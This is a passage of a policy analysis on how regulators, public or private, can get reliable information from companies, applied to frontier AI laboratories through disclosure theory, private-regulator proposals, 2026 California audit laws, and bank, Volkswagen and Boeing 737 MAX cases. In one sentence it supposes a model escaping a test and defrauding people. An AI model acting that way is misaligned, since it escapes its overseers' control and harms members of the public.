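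Suppose, for illustration, that a rule's strictness runs from 0 to 100, that 50 would serve the public best, and that industry influence lowers it by 20. An agency that starts at 50 will end at 30. If it limits the industry's influence to 5 points, it will end at 45, but companies will have much less reason to produce evidence. If it leaves their influence alone and starts at 70, it will end at 50 with more evidence. Even if it misjudges and starts at 65, it will end at 45, the same strictness it would reach by limiting influence.

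A government could create this kind of bias by appointing known critics of the industry. It could also write a harsh default into the law that takes effect if the agency misses a deadline for issuing a rule. Tai finds support for the idea in financial regulation and in a 1984 law on hazardous waste. In those cases, starting further from the industry's position led companies to provide more information and resulted in a final rule they liked less.

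In a published reply, *Holding Tight to the Reigns in Harnessing Industry Influence*, Wagner (2016) agrees that companies could produce much more useful information with the right incentives, but doubts that a hostile starting point will reliably bring it out. Companies facing a rule they dislike can lobby Congress or the president, or challenge the agency's legal authority in court, without producing new facts about the hazard. In the numerical example, a harsher starting point might provoke a political campaign that lowers the rule by 40 points instead of 20.

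The information that agencies do receive may be poor. Wagner cites a review that found initial cost estimates were at least double the actual costs for 11 of 12 regulatory initiatives. An agency that attracts more such estimates has to spend more time checking them. She is also unimpressed by one sign of success that Tai reports, which is that the official explanation of a 2014 rule on money market funds was longer and repeatedly referred to industry comments. A longer explanation does not by itself show that a rule is better informed.

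Companies may also have reasons to withhold facts that would help them with the regulator. A company's study showing that a chemical is only mildly associated with hormone disruption could persuade the agency to relax a strict rule, but people who believe the chemical harmed them could use the study in court. Sometimes the facts do not exist yet. If nobody can establish a safe level of a chemical for children, requiring the company to prove one may lead to excessive regulation.

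For these reasons, Wagner thinks a hostile starting point works only if companies have valuable information they would otherwise withhold, supplying it is their best way to soften the rule, and the agency can check it cheaply. She thinks the approach is more promising for enforcing existing rules than for writing new ones. Under one US air pollution programme, power plants must monitor their own emissions. If a monitor breaks down, the EPA assumes that emissions during the gap were close to the worst case. Otherwise, a plant could benefit from neglecting its monitor.

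### What silence reveals

The EPA's response to a broken monitor applies a more general idea about disclosure. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied a decision maker who depends on people with a stake in the decision, who can provide evidence that the decision maker can verify. Even if these people all have the same bias, a decision maker who understands the subject, knows what they want and draws the right conclusions from their silence may still learn everything relevant.

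A simple example, not taken from the paper, illustrates this. A product has a safety score from 1 to 5. The firm knows the score and wants the overseer to believe it is high. It may stay silent but cannot lie. If the overseer assumes that every silent firm's product scores 1, any firm with a higher score does better by disclosing it. Only firms that score 1 have nothing to gain from disclosure, so the overseer correctly infers every product's score.

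The overseer would reach the same point by repeatedly correcting its estimate. If it began by treating silence as an average score of 3, firms with a 4 or 5 would disclose. The remaining firms would average 2, so those with a 3 would disclose. Firms with a 1 or 2 would then average 1.5, so those with a 2 would disclose too.

This reasoning fails if the overseer does not know whether the firm has a score to disclose. Suppose only half of firms have run the test, untested products are as likely to be safe as tested ones, and a firm cannot prove it has not run the test. Out of 100 firms, 50 have no result, and the other 50 are split evenly among the five scores, with 10 firms at each.

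| Firms | Number | What they do | Sum of true scores if silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 50 | Stay silent | 50 × 3 = 150 |
| Score of 1 | 10 | Stay silent | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Score of 2 | 10 | Stay silent | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| Score of 3, 4 or 5 | 30 | Disclose | Not silent |

The 70 silent firms have a combined score of 180, an average of about 2.57. An overseer that judges silence correctly will treat each of them as a 2.57, so firms with a 1 or 2 gain by hiding their results, and those with a 3 or more gain by disclosing them. The overseer still cannot tell the 20 firms that are hiding bad results from the 50 that have no results.

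More testing helps, but the worst results are the last to come out. If nine in ten firms had run the test, silence would be worth about 1.71, so firms with a 2 would disclose it. Firms with a 1 would still stay silent, because they could not be told apart from the few that had not run the test.

The overseer could always treat silence as a score of 1, and every tested firm with a higher score would then disclose it. But untested products, whose true average is 3, would also get a 1. That may be acceptable if the firm could easily run the test, since the low score gives it a reason to do so. The EPA can assume the worst about a broken monitor because the law requires the plant to have a working one, so missing data is itself a failure to comply. An overseer of a new technology may not know which tests are possible, let alone which ones a company has run.

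To use silence as evidence, the overseer must know which tests exist, perhaps through audits or a duty to register tests before running them. The example also assumes that firms cannot lie, so in practice the overseer must be able to detect false results. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* drops that assumption and considers how costly evidence is to produce. If a firm that has behaved well can produce favourable evidence more cheaply than one that has not, rewarding such evidence can encourage good behaviour even when some of the evidence is false. That helps with deterrence, but an overseer deciding whether a product is safe still needs to know whether the result is true.

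### When rival informants help

A regulator that knows too little to interpret a company's silence can't always rely on another company to fill the gap. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between informants is not generally enough to make up for a decision maker's ignorance, though it can be when their interests are sufficiently opposed.

In the safety example, suppose a competitor can see the firm's test result and will win customers if the overseer thinks badly of the product. The firm will disclose a 4 or 5, and the competitor will disclose a 1 or 2. The overseer no longer needs to know how often firms run the test, because the competitor always wants to reveal a bad result.

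The outcome is different if the overseer is setting one rule for the whole industry and every company wants it to be lax. Suppose two companies each have an independent, even chance of having tested the same hazard, and both will hide a score of 1 or 2. An overseer that takes silence at face value learns nothing more by asking the second company. A sceptical overseer learns a little, because two companies are less likely than one to have run no test. If both are silent, it estimates the score at about 2.18, rather than the 2.57 it would estimate from one company's silence. That is still more than 2, so the companies keep hiding the bad results. If they rely on the same laboratory, asking both is no better than asking one.

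A useful informant therefore needs both evidence and a reason to disclose it. Consumer groups often have a reason but no evidence. Competing manufacturers may have evidence but withhold it because they prefer the same weak rule. S.C. Johnson knew that aerosols could work without chlorofluorocarbons, and it had a reason to say so because it had less to lose from a ban than its competitors.

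## The case for moving the judging out of government

Most of the methods for getting reliable information out of companies demand a lot of the overseer. Some writers on AI doubt that a central government regulator will ever know enough to use them well. They want competent private organisations to judge the companies, and the government to supervise those organisations.

### Why a central regulator would defer

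*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) applies this argument to AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models. Ball thinks regulators in complex technical fields find it hard not to defer to the companies' expertise, even when nobody is corrupt.

Ball also objects that a central regulator, even one with plenty of experts, would give industries a single place to lobby for rules that slow AI down. Lawyers, universities, health care providers and media companies all stand to lose business to AI. They could lobby, for example, for a requirement that a licensed professional review AI work that competes with their own.

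Ball also expects Congress to underfund the regulator. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces US export controls on AI chips. These controls have often had support from both parties, yet the bureau lacks the money to enforce them properly and runs on outdated computer systems. Government agencies are also slow to adopt new technology, and Ball thinks overseeing AI will require AI tools.

His last objection is that laboratories may refuse to share sensitive information with a government body that could use it against them, or pass it to another agency that would. Ball thinks they would be more open with a neutral private body. But they might trust it more because they have less to fear from it, which would make it a weaker judge.

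Ball acknowledges that the British and American AI safety institutes have, by most accounts, recruited capable staff. He therefore bases his case against a central regulator more on money, tools, trust and political pressure than on a shortage of knowledgeable officials.

### Ball's private regulators

Under Ball's plan, a legislature would set up a government commission to license private regulators. The system would work as follows:

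1. The commission licenses organisations that have technical and legal credibility and can show that they are independent of the industry. It can license several, each with its own standards and methods.
2. A laboratory chooses one of them and applies for certification. No laboratory has to take part.
3. The private regulator checks the laboratory against its published safety and security standards, and audits it once a year.
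4. While the laboratory is certified, people harmed by someone's misuse of its models cannot sue it in tort, the branch of civil law that covers injury and damage to property.
5. The commission periodically audits each private regulator and decides whether to renew its licence.

Protection from lawsuits is the main reason for a laboratory to join. If criminals used a certified laboratory's model to commit fraud, their victims could not sue the laboratory, much as they could not sue a telephone company for a fraudulent call. The protection would not cover a laboratory that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the laboratory's own use of a model, for example if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people.

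A laboratory that stopped meeting the standards could lose its protection from lawsuits. A private regulator that ignored violations could lose its licence, and every laboratory it had certified would then lose protection too. Ball wants this to discourage laboratories from choosing the most lenient regulator, because a disaster caused by one of its clients would expose the others to lawsuits.

This penalty may be too severe to use often. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a single private regulator could end up certifying most of them. If the commission revoked that regulator's licence, much of the industry would lose protection at once, including laboratories that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls the penalty blunt and intends it for serious misconduct. A regulator that was only somewhat lax might reasonably expect to keep its licence.

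The government would also measure very little at first. The commission would assess whether applicants had the technical ability to certify laboratories, and investigate suspected negligence, but Ball would not give it broad rulemaking power. He suggests lawmakers could later set targets, such as a maximum number of incidents in which a model causes injury or property damage. Until then, the commission would have to judge private regulators mainly by their methods.

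### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) give the government a larger role. They first published the idea in 2019, and Ball credits an earlier version of their paper as one of his main inspirations. In their plan, companies would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator. The government would choose the results it wanted, and private regulators would compete to find cheaper and more effective ways to achieve them.

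For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might require access to data from its clients' cars and use machine learning to spot risky behaviour. The government would track accidents among each regulator's clients, and could suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients had too many accidents.

Companies would not get protection from lawsuits in return. They could choose and switch regulators based on cost and efficiency, and might use the same one in several countries. Private regulators are not supposed to compete by offering laxer standards, because each must achieve the government's required results to keep its licence. The arrangement therefore depends on the government being able to measure those results.

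Hadfield and Clark's main example for AI is reducing the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. Governments can count car accidents, but this risk is much harder to measure. Under their proposal, a government expert group would license firms to "red-team" the models, or attack them to find weaknesses. To get a licence, a firm would have to show that its work justified high confidence in a model's resistance to the best available attacks, and the group would decide what counted as high confidence.

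The group could not reasonably wait to count biological attacks, so it would have to judge how good the tests were. This is much the same technical judgment that the plan was supposed to move out of government. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need more technical staff, but argue that the job would be more manageable because officials might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

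That saving largely disappears at the frontier, where there are few companies to oversee. Hadfield and Clark also warn that a competitive market is hard to sustain if only two or three companies make a particular type of AI. Each private regulator needs several clients and has to believe that it could lose them. Ball favors starting with frontier AI partly because it has few laboratories, which makes the industry easier for the law to follow, but the small number also makes competition between private regulators least likely to work there.

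Two of the three authors have ties to laboratories. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to pay for its own regulation under his plan. Dean Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026, the year after he published a proposal that would protect laboratories like OpenAI from some lawsuits. These ties are a reason to look closely at what each plan would give the laboratories, though they do not make either argument wrong.

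### What governments and companies adopted in 2026

Several measures in 2026 gave private auditors or evaluators a role in overseeing AI, but they differ in what they require and of whom.

| Measure | What it provides | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | The state gives official status to qualified private auditors | Auditors that want the status; no company has to use one |
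| California's AB 1405 | AI auditors must register and meet independence rules | Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law, from 2029 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits, from 2028 | AI developers the law covers |
| White House accord of 29 September | AI companies police themselves | Nobody; the accord is voluntary |
| Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI in September | Outside evaluators work inside the companies | Nobody; each company made its own promise |

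SB 813 began as something close to Ball's plan. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, an AI policy organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. An early version, summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), would have given immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by an AI model that a state-approved private body had certified. By January 2026 the bill also included a state commission on AI standards and safety.

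Neither the immunity nor the commission became law. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed amendments in August that removed the commission and the state's duty to develop safety standards. The amendments also made clear that no company had to undergo an audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), under the final law an audit is relevant to a lawsuit over harm from an AI model but does not settle it.

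California thus kept the officially approved private judges but removed most of the reward for using them, along with the state standards the judges might have applied. A laboratory that expects a good result may still want an audit to show to customers or a court, but one that expects a bad result can choose not to have one.

Under AB 1405, auditors may not review their own earlier work, or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Each report must describe the audit's limits and explain how to fix any deficiencies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, told CBS News that the state could not expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring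 independent audits, assessments*). The company still decides whether to commission an audit under these laws.

The White House accord is weaker still. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it has no legal force. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that, as of early November, the administration had still not said how it would monitor companies' compliance.

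In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. An evaluator inside a laboratory could see problems that never reach a written report. But a laboratory that lets evaluators in voluntarily can later restrict what they see or ask them to leave.

California may make such access more secure. On 18 September Newsom ordered a state agency to recommend, by 16 November, whether approved auditors could work on site at frontier laboratories. The agency also had to consider independent checks on the laboratories' safety plans and risk assessments. It has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving auditors under SB 813, so the pledges came before California had any approved auditors.

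### The private judge needs access too

A private regulator faces the same information problem as a government one. Either can study an unreleased model only if the laboratory grants access or the law requires it to. Both also need to know how the laboratory trained the model, what its internal tests found and which safeguards it plans to use. Ball expects the gap in knowledge to persist, although he thinks a specialised private body could narrow it.

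Private evaluators already depend on the laboratories in this way. Hadfield and Clark note that laboratories have begun to retain nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, as well as consulting firms. In 2023 Anthropic hired one of these firms, Gryphon Scientific, to examine whether its systems could speed up efforts to build biological weapons. Such work can produce findings that the laboratory would not have reached alone. But an evaluator that wants to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the laboratory even if it charges no fee, and a consulting firm's fee gives it another reason.

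Private evaluators hire from the same small pool of specialists. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. Ball expects private regulators to need some people from the industry, and recognises that they may still have a financial stake in it. He suggests making them sell their investments, keeping recent industry employees off the regulators' boards and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. Governments could apply similar rules to their own regulators, so these safeguards are not an advantage of private regulation.

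Hadfield and Clark anticipate much of this objection. They warn that private regulators might help clients cheat to win their business. They reply that government regulators already face capture and depend on industry for information, and that a market would give officials more ways to detect a problem. Officials could get data and expertise from several private regulators, each of which would have a reason to report a competitor that was attracting clients by being lenient.

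Compulsory regulation would help with access. If every laboratory had to hire a licensed regulator, none could turn them all away. A laboratory could still replace a demanding regulator with an easier one, but only if the easier one had kept its licence. Ball's voluntary system is weaker here, because a laboratory that dislikes all the private regulators can stay out and accept the risk of being sued.

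It is less clear that competing regulators would expose one another. A private regulator may want to report a lenient rival, but it would not normally see data from the rival's clients. It might learn something when a client switched regulators, but otherwise it would have no evidence.

Hadfield and Clark discuss two failures of this kind of private oversight: the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX. They argue that the government did not formally oversee the rating agencies and protected them from liability for errors, while the FAA's oversight of Boeing was badly underfunded. They conclude that private judges need well-funded government oversight. Ball's doubts about Congress would also apply to the budget for that oversight.

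### Paying a private regulator to be careful

Even a private regulator with full access may not test thoroughly, because fees from laboratories may not cover the extra cost. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to examine whether a government could solve this by paying private regulators itself.

In the model, a private regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. Laboratories see its choice before they decide whether to develop AI safely or cut corners to move faster. Bova and colleagues compare two kinds of government payment. A bounty rewards the regulator only for catching unsafe laboratories. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any that fails to catch an unsafe laboratory.

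In their main illustration, careful regulation costs 1 unit more per laboratory than careless regulation. The government's payment is 1.2 units. A careful regulator catches an unsafe laboratory 60% of the time, and a careless one never does. Their formulas then give these average profits for the regulator:

| How laboratories behave | Bounty: careful | Bounty: careless | Vigilant: careful | Vigilant: careless |
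|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safely | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safely only if the regulator is careful | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most because it covers the case where the regulator's care changes what laboratories do. Under the bounty, a careful regulator makes its clients behave safely, so it has nobody to catch and loses 1 unit. A careless regulator also catches nobody, but it saves the cost of testing. A larger bounty would not help, because a careful regulator would still have no violations to report.

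The vigilant payment solves this problem. A careful regulator keeps the 1.2 units because its clients are safe, and makes a profit of 0.2. A careless regulator loses the payment because its clients cut corners and it fails to catch them. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good testing.

The top row shows a remaining weakness. If laboratories always behave safely, a careless regulator has no unsafe behaviour to miss and earns 1.2 units, six times as much as a careful one. Regulators may therefore relax after a long period without trouble, and laboratories may start cutting corners again. Bova and colleagues find this pattern when they simulate regulators and laboratories that copy their more successful peers. Under bounties, regulators stop investing in good tests and laboratories behave as if there were no regulation. Under vigilant payments, many regulators invest where it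 would deter dangerous behaviour, but some still do not.

A bigger vigilant payment would persuade more regulators to be careful, but it could also slow down laboratories whose work carries little risk. Bova and colleagues find that regulatory markets with vigilant payments balance these concerns better than direct government regulation when the risks are uncertain. However, their model matches laboratories with regulators, so it leaves out one of the main worries about such markets, which is that laboratories will look for a lenient regulator.

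The model also assumes that the government finds out when a private regulator has missed something. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the government would need its own strong capacity to monitor the industry. Without it, officials would not know whose payment to take back. Careful and careless regulators would then receive the same amount, and in the model neither would have a reason to invest in better tests.

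## Whether company data mislead an overseer who cannot check them

A government agency and a licensed private regulator would both start from data the company supplied. Someone has to measure the same thing independently to find out how far such data can mislead them. Researchers and investigators have done this for bank loans, Volkswagen's diesel cars and, after two crashes, the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX.

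### How banks came to set their own capital requirements

A bank's capital is the money that belongs to its shareholders. It absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything, so regulators require a minimum. An international committee of bank supervisors negotiates common standards for that minimum, called the Basel accords.

Under the first accord, a bank needed capital worth 8% of an ordinary company loan, whether the borrower was sound or close to collapse. That encouraged banks to pick riskier borrowers, who paid more interest but whose loans required no extra capital. The second accord, Basel II, let banks replace the fixed requirement with one based on their own estimates, most importantly of the probability that the borrower will default within a year. A formula turns that probability into a risk weight, and the bank multiplies the loan by the weight and holds capital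 worth 8% of the result.

The Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) gives examples of these weights (IRB stands for "internal ratings-based"). They assume that the loan has two and a half years to run and that the bank would lose 45% of it in a default. For a loan of €100 million to a large company, they produce these requirements:

| Bank's estimate of default probability | Risk weight | Capital required |
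|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 122.16% | €9.77m |
| 2.0% | 114.86% | €9.19m |
| 1.0% | 92.32% | €7.39m |
| 0.5% | 69.61% | €5.57m |
| 0.1% | 29.65% | €2.37m |
| 0.05% | 19.65% | €1.57m |

A bank that lowers its estimate from 1% to 0.5% saves €1.82 million of capital, while the same half-point reduction from 2.5% to 2% saves only €0.58 million. A bank that wants to hold less capital therefore gains most by slightly lowering its estimates for borrowers that appear safe.

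### What German banks reported

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested whether banks' estimates of default risk changed once their capital requirements depended on them. Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, and 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data, mostly very large ones, chose to use their own estimates. The supervisor had to approve each model first, so these banks moved their loans to the new system in batches over several years. During that time, each bank reported default estimates both for loans whose capital requirements depended on those estimates and for loans still under the old fixed requirement.

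| Averages for the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Loans whose capital depended on the estimate | Loans with a fixed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated default probability | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Actual default rate | 2.59% | 2.17% |
| Interest rate | 8.76% | 7.92% |

The banks predicted too few defaults on loans for which their estimates determined capital, and slightly too many on the other loans. Both groups of loans went through the same recession, so the difference is hard to explain by the tendency of models built on past data to predict too few defaults in a recession. The estimates that determined capital were also too low in every year of the study, including during the recovery.

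Because the two groups might have contained different kinds of company, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from at least two of these banks, where one bank had moved its loan to the new system and another had not. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they were used to set the bank's capital requirement. Correcting an error of that size in the median estimate would raise the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

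The largest errors were among the loans that looked safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks put the average default probability at 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Some of this gap arises because a group selected for low estimates will include many that were too low by chance. But chance alone would also make the highest estimates too high, and even in the highest quarter, defaults were about 1.2 times the estimates. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

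Interest rates are the best evidence that banks knew about the risk. On average, banks charged more for the loans whose risk they understated, even when lending to the same company in the same year. This evidence is weaker than the default figures, because Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates from other records and could do so for only a small part of the sample. Part of the gap may also be unintentional, because a company will tend to borrow from the bank whose model gives it the lowest risk estimate, so a bank will win many of the loans that its model wrongly rates as safe.

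The problem lay mainly in new lending. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans when the new rules began to apply to those loans. But by 2009, their estimates understated actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. The study does not accuse the banks of fraud, and the supervisor had approved their models. Loan officers may simply have stopped recording unfavourable impressions of a borrower that would have raised the requirement.

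A supervisor would have found this hard to detect. Many banks had more than 100 models, and supervisors examined them one at a time. If a model put the default probability of 1,000 loans at 0.1% when the true figure was 0.2%, the supervisor would expect one default a year and see two on average. But even if the model were right and defaults were independent, two or more would occur in about one year in four. Behn and colleagues could pool data from all 45 banks over five years, and they had interest rates, which the supervisors did not see.

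### What American banks reported about the same loans

Large loans often come from a syndicate, a group of banks that each lend a share. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) uses these loans to compare what different banks told US regulators about the same borrower at the same time. The data cover 15 very large banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, Plosser and Santos measured how far a bank's default estimate was from the syndicate's median.

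One bank's default estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates, by about 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point of difference in capital ratio. The relationship was stronger for loans that made up a large part of a bank's portfolio, and for borrowers without publicly traded shares. Less public information exists about those borrowers, so a bank has more discretion in rating them.

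Plosser and Santos found that individual banks also tended to report lower risk at times when they had less capital. Permanent differences in caution between banks would not explain this, although a cautious bank might hold more capital and judge its borrowers to be riskier without any intention of misleading a regulator. The risk estimates of low-capital banks were also a poorer guide to the interest rates they charged, so these banks seem to have set prices using information that they left out of their reports.

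The American study compares banks' estimates with one another, not with actual defaults, so it can't show which banks were right. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links differences in estimates for the same borrower to banks' credit models and private information as well as to their incentives. A bank with an unusually low estimate may therefore know something the others do not. A supervisor can compare banks' estimates to decide which loans to examine, but the comparison can't replace the examination.

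### Limits on banks' models

Regulators have since restricted these models. The 2017 revisions to the Basel rules raised the lowest default probability a bank may use and introduced an "output floor". Once the floor is fully in force, a bank's models cannot reduce its total capital requirement below 72.5% of the amount required under the standard rules. If that amount is €8 billion, the bank must hold at least €5.8 billion.

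The minimum default probability for a company is now 0.05%, which would have had little effect on the German loans with an average estimate of 0.06%. The output floor is a stronger protection because it works even if the supervisor never finds the error in a model. But it also makes the capital requirement less sensitive to real differences in risk, the weakness Basel II set out to correct. The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025 and is due to reach the full level in 2030. Britain has scheduled its version to start in January 2027.

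Regulators have also put more effort into checking. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of banks' models that involved about 100 staff and more than 200 on-site examinations. Behn and colleagues doubt that more supervisors, or models written by supervisors, would solve the problem, because banks would still learn where the official model understated the risk of loans and make more of those loans.

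The United States plans to go further. In March 2026 its federal bank regulators proposed new capital rules for the largest banks that would remove banks' own models from the calculation of credit risk. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the proposal replaces a 2023 plan that the regulators are withdrawing. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, says large banks currently calculate their capital requirement in two ways and must meet the stricter result. An American bank therefore already had less to gain from a low estimate of risk than a German one.

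Banks would still use models for market risk, the risk of losses on trading. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, says the proposal adds a standard calculation for regulators to fall back on. The rules were not yet final on 1 December, when EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to complete them.

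### Volkswagen's diesels

Years can pass before anyone knows whether a bank's estimate about the future was right, but anyone with the right instruments can measure a car's exhaust in a day. Volkswagen still misled American regulators for about six years, because they tested its diesels only in a laboratory.

Carmakers ran the official emissions test themselves and sent the results to the EPA, which repeated the test on some models. During the test, the car sat on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the pattern and ran the emission controls fully only during the test, so the EPA's repeat tests produced the same misleading results.

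The evidence against Volkswagen came from people who were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. The council expected the cars to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The researchers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle.

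The US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, was 0.07 grams per mile. The researchers reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that amount on the road and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit in most conditions. Both Volkswagens met the limit in the California regulator's laboratory.

The contract cost well under $100,000. Regulators needed more than another year to get an explanation from Volkswagen, which meanwhile blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval from its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software used for the deception.

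Regulators had reason to suspect that an engine might behave differently outside the laboratory. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled with the US government over software that allowed higher emissions on the highway. The knowledge and equipment to check for this existed, but nobody routinely used them on diesel cars.

Fraud was only part of the problem with diesel testing. The British government tested 37 diesel models in 2016 and found no other manufacturer using software like Volkswagen's. Even so, the newest models emitted on average about six times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxide when driven on the road. Carmakers knew the test conditions and had designed the cars for them, often within the rules as regulators then interpreted them.

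### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

While the FAA was deciding whether to approve the 737 MAX, nobody outside Boeing could buy one and test it the way an outsider could with a Volkswagen.

Certifying an airliner involves thousands of findings that a part of the design complies with the rules. Under delegated certification, the FAA decides which findings to make itself and leaves the rest to a unit inside the company. By the time of the MAX crashes, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, whom Boeing selected, paid and managed. A few dozen FAA employees oversaw them. The arrangement is meant to free FAA engineers for the parts of a design that are new or dangerous, but they can identify those parts only if the company describes the design accurately.

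The 737 MAX had a new software function, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In the early design, it operated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees for each activation. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

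The FAA knew that MCAS existed. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, FAA flight-test staff also knew about the 2016 change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that Boeing's documents had described MCAS in fragments, which made it hard for the FAA to assess the system as a whole.

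The majority staff of the House transportation committee published a harsher account in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within four seconds, and the company did not give the FAA the simulator result. In 2013 Boeing employees discussed presenting MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a new function might bring more certification work and pilot training. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

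Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

Missing information does not fully explain the FAA's actions. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash followed. Experts also disagreed about how much to blame delegation. In January 2020, a committee advising the transport secretary concluded that the delegation system was effective and worth keeping.

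Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- Companies must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features.
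- The FAA approves the individual employees who act for it, and the company may not interfere with their work.

The first two provisions directly address the missing simulator result. But the FAA still depends on a company to recognise that a test result matters and to report it. A penalty for hiding the result will have little effect if the company expects nobody to find out.

The FAA has since returned some work to Boeing. Before delivery, each new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after production problems. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch production. The change does not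 give Boeing more authority to approve a new design like MCAS.

### False, selected and withheld data

Company data can mislead an overseer if they are false, if the company chose which to share, or if the most important facts are missing. Each problem requires a different kind of check.

| Problem | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False data | Volkswagen concealed software that made its test results meaningless | A test under conditions the company cannot predict |
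| True but selected data | Boeing relied on a single nail test for the 787 battery | Results from other tests, companies or researchers |
| Data never passed on | Boeing kept the 10-second simulator result from the FAA | Access to internal records, or an employee who reports it |

Real cases do not always fit one row. Volkswagen's laboratory readings were accurate measurements of the car's emissions during the test, but the company lied about how the car worked. A bank's low default estimate might leave out a loan officer's doubts or be an honest mistake, and an overseer looking only at the number could not tell which.

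The resources needed to check company data also varied widely. A small research contract was enough for the cars, because they were on sale and the test instruments already existed. The German bank study needed no new measurements, but it did need a central register of large loans and several years of defaults. To check MCAS, an outsider would have needed Boeing's software, a suitable simulator and trained pilots. The FAA took 20 months to let the MAX fly again, even though the fault was known and had drawn worldwide attention.

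Withheld data are the hardest for an overseer to deal with, because it cannot repeat a test it does not know about. Checking every document that Boeing submitted on MCAS would not have revealed the simulator result.

The Volkswagen and 737 MAX cases prove that serious deception or omission is possible in a closely regulated industry, but they can't be used to estimate how often company data mislead. Both cases are famous because reporting failed, and companies that report accurately don't cause scandals that would bring them to attention.

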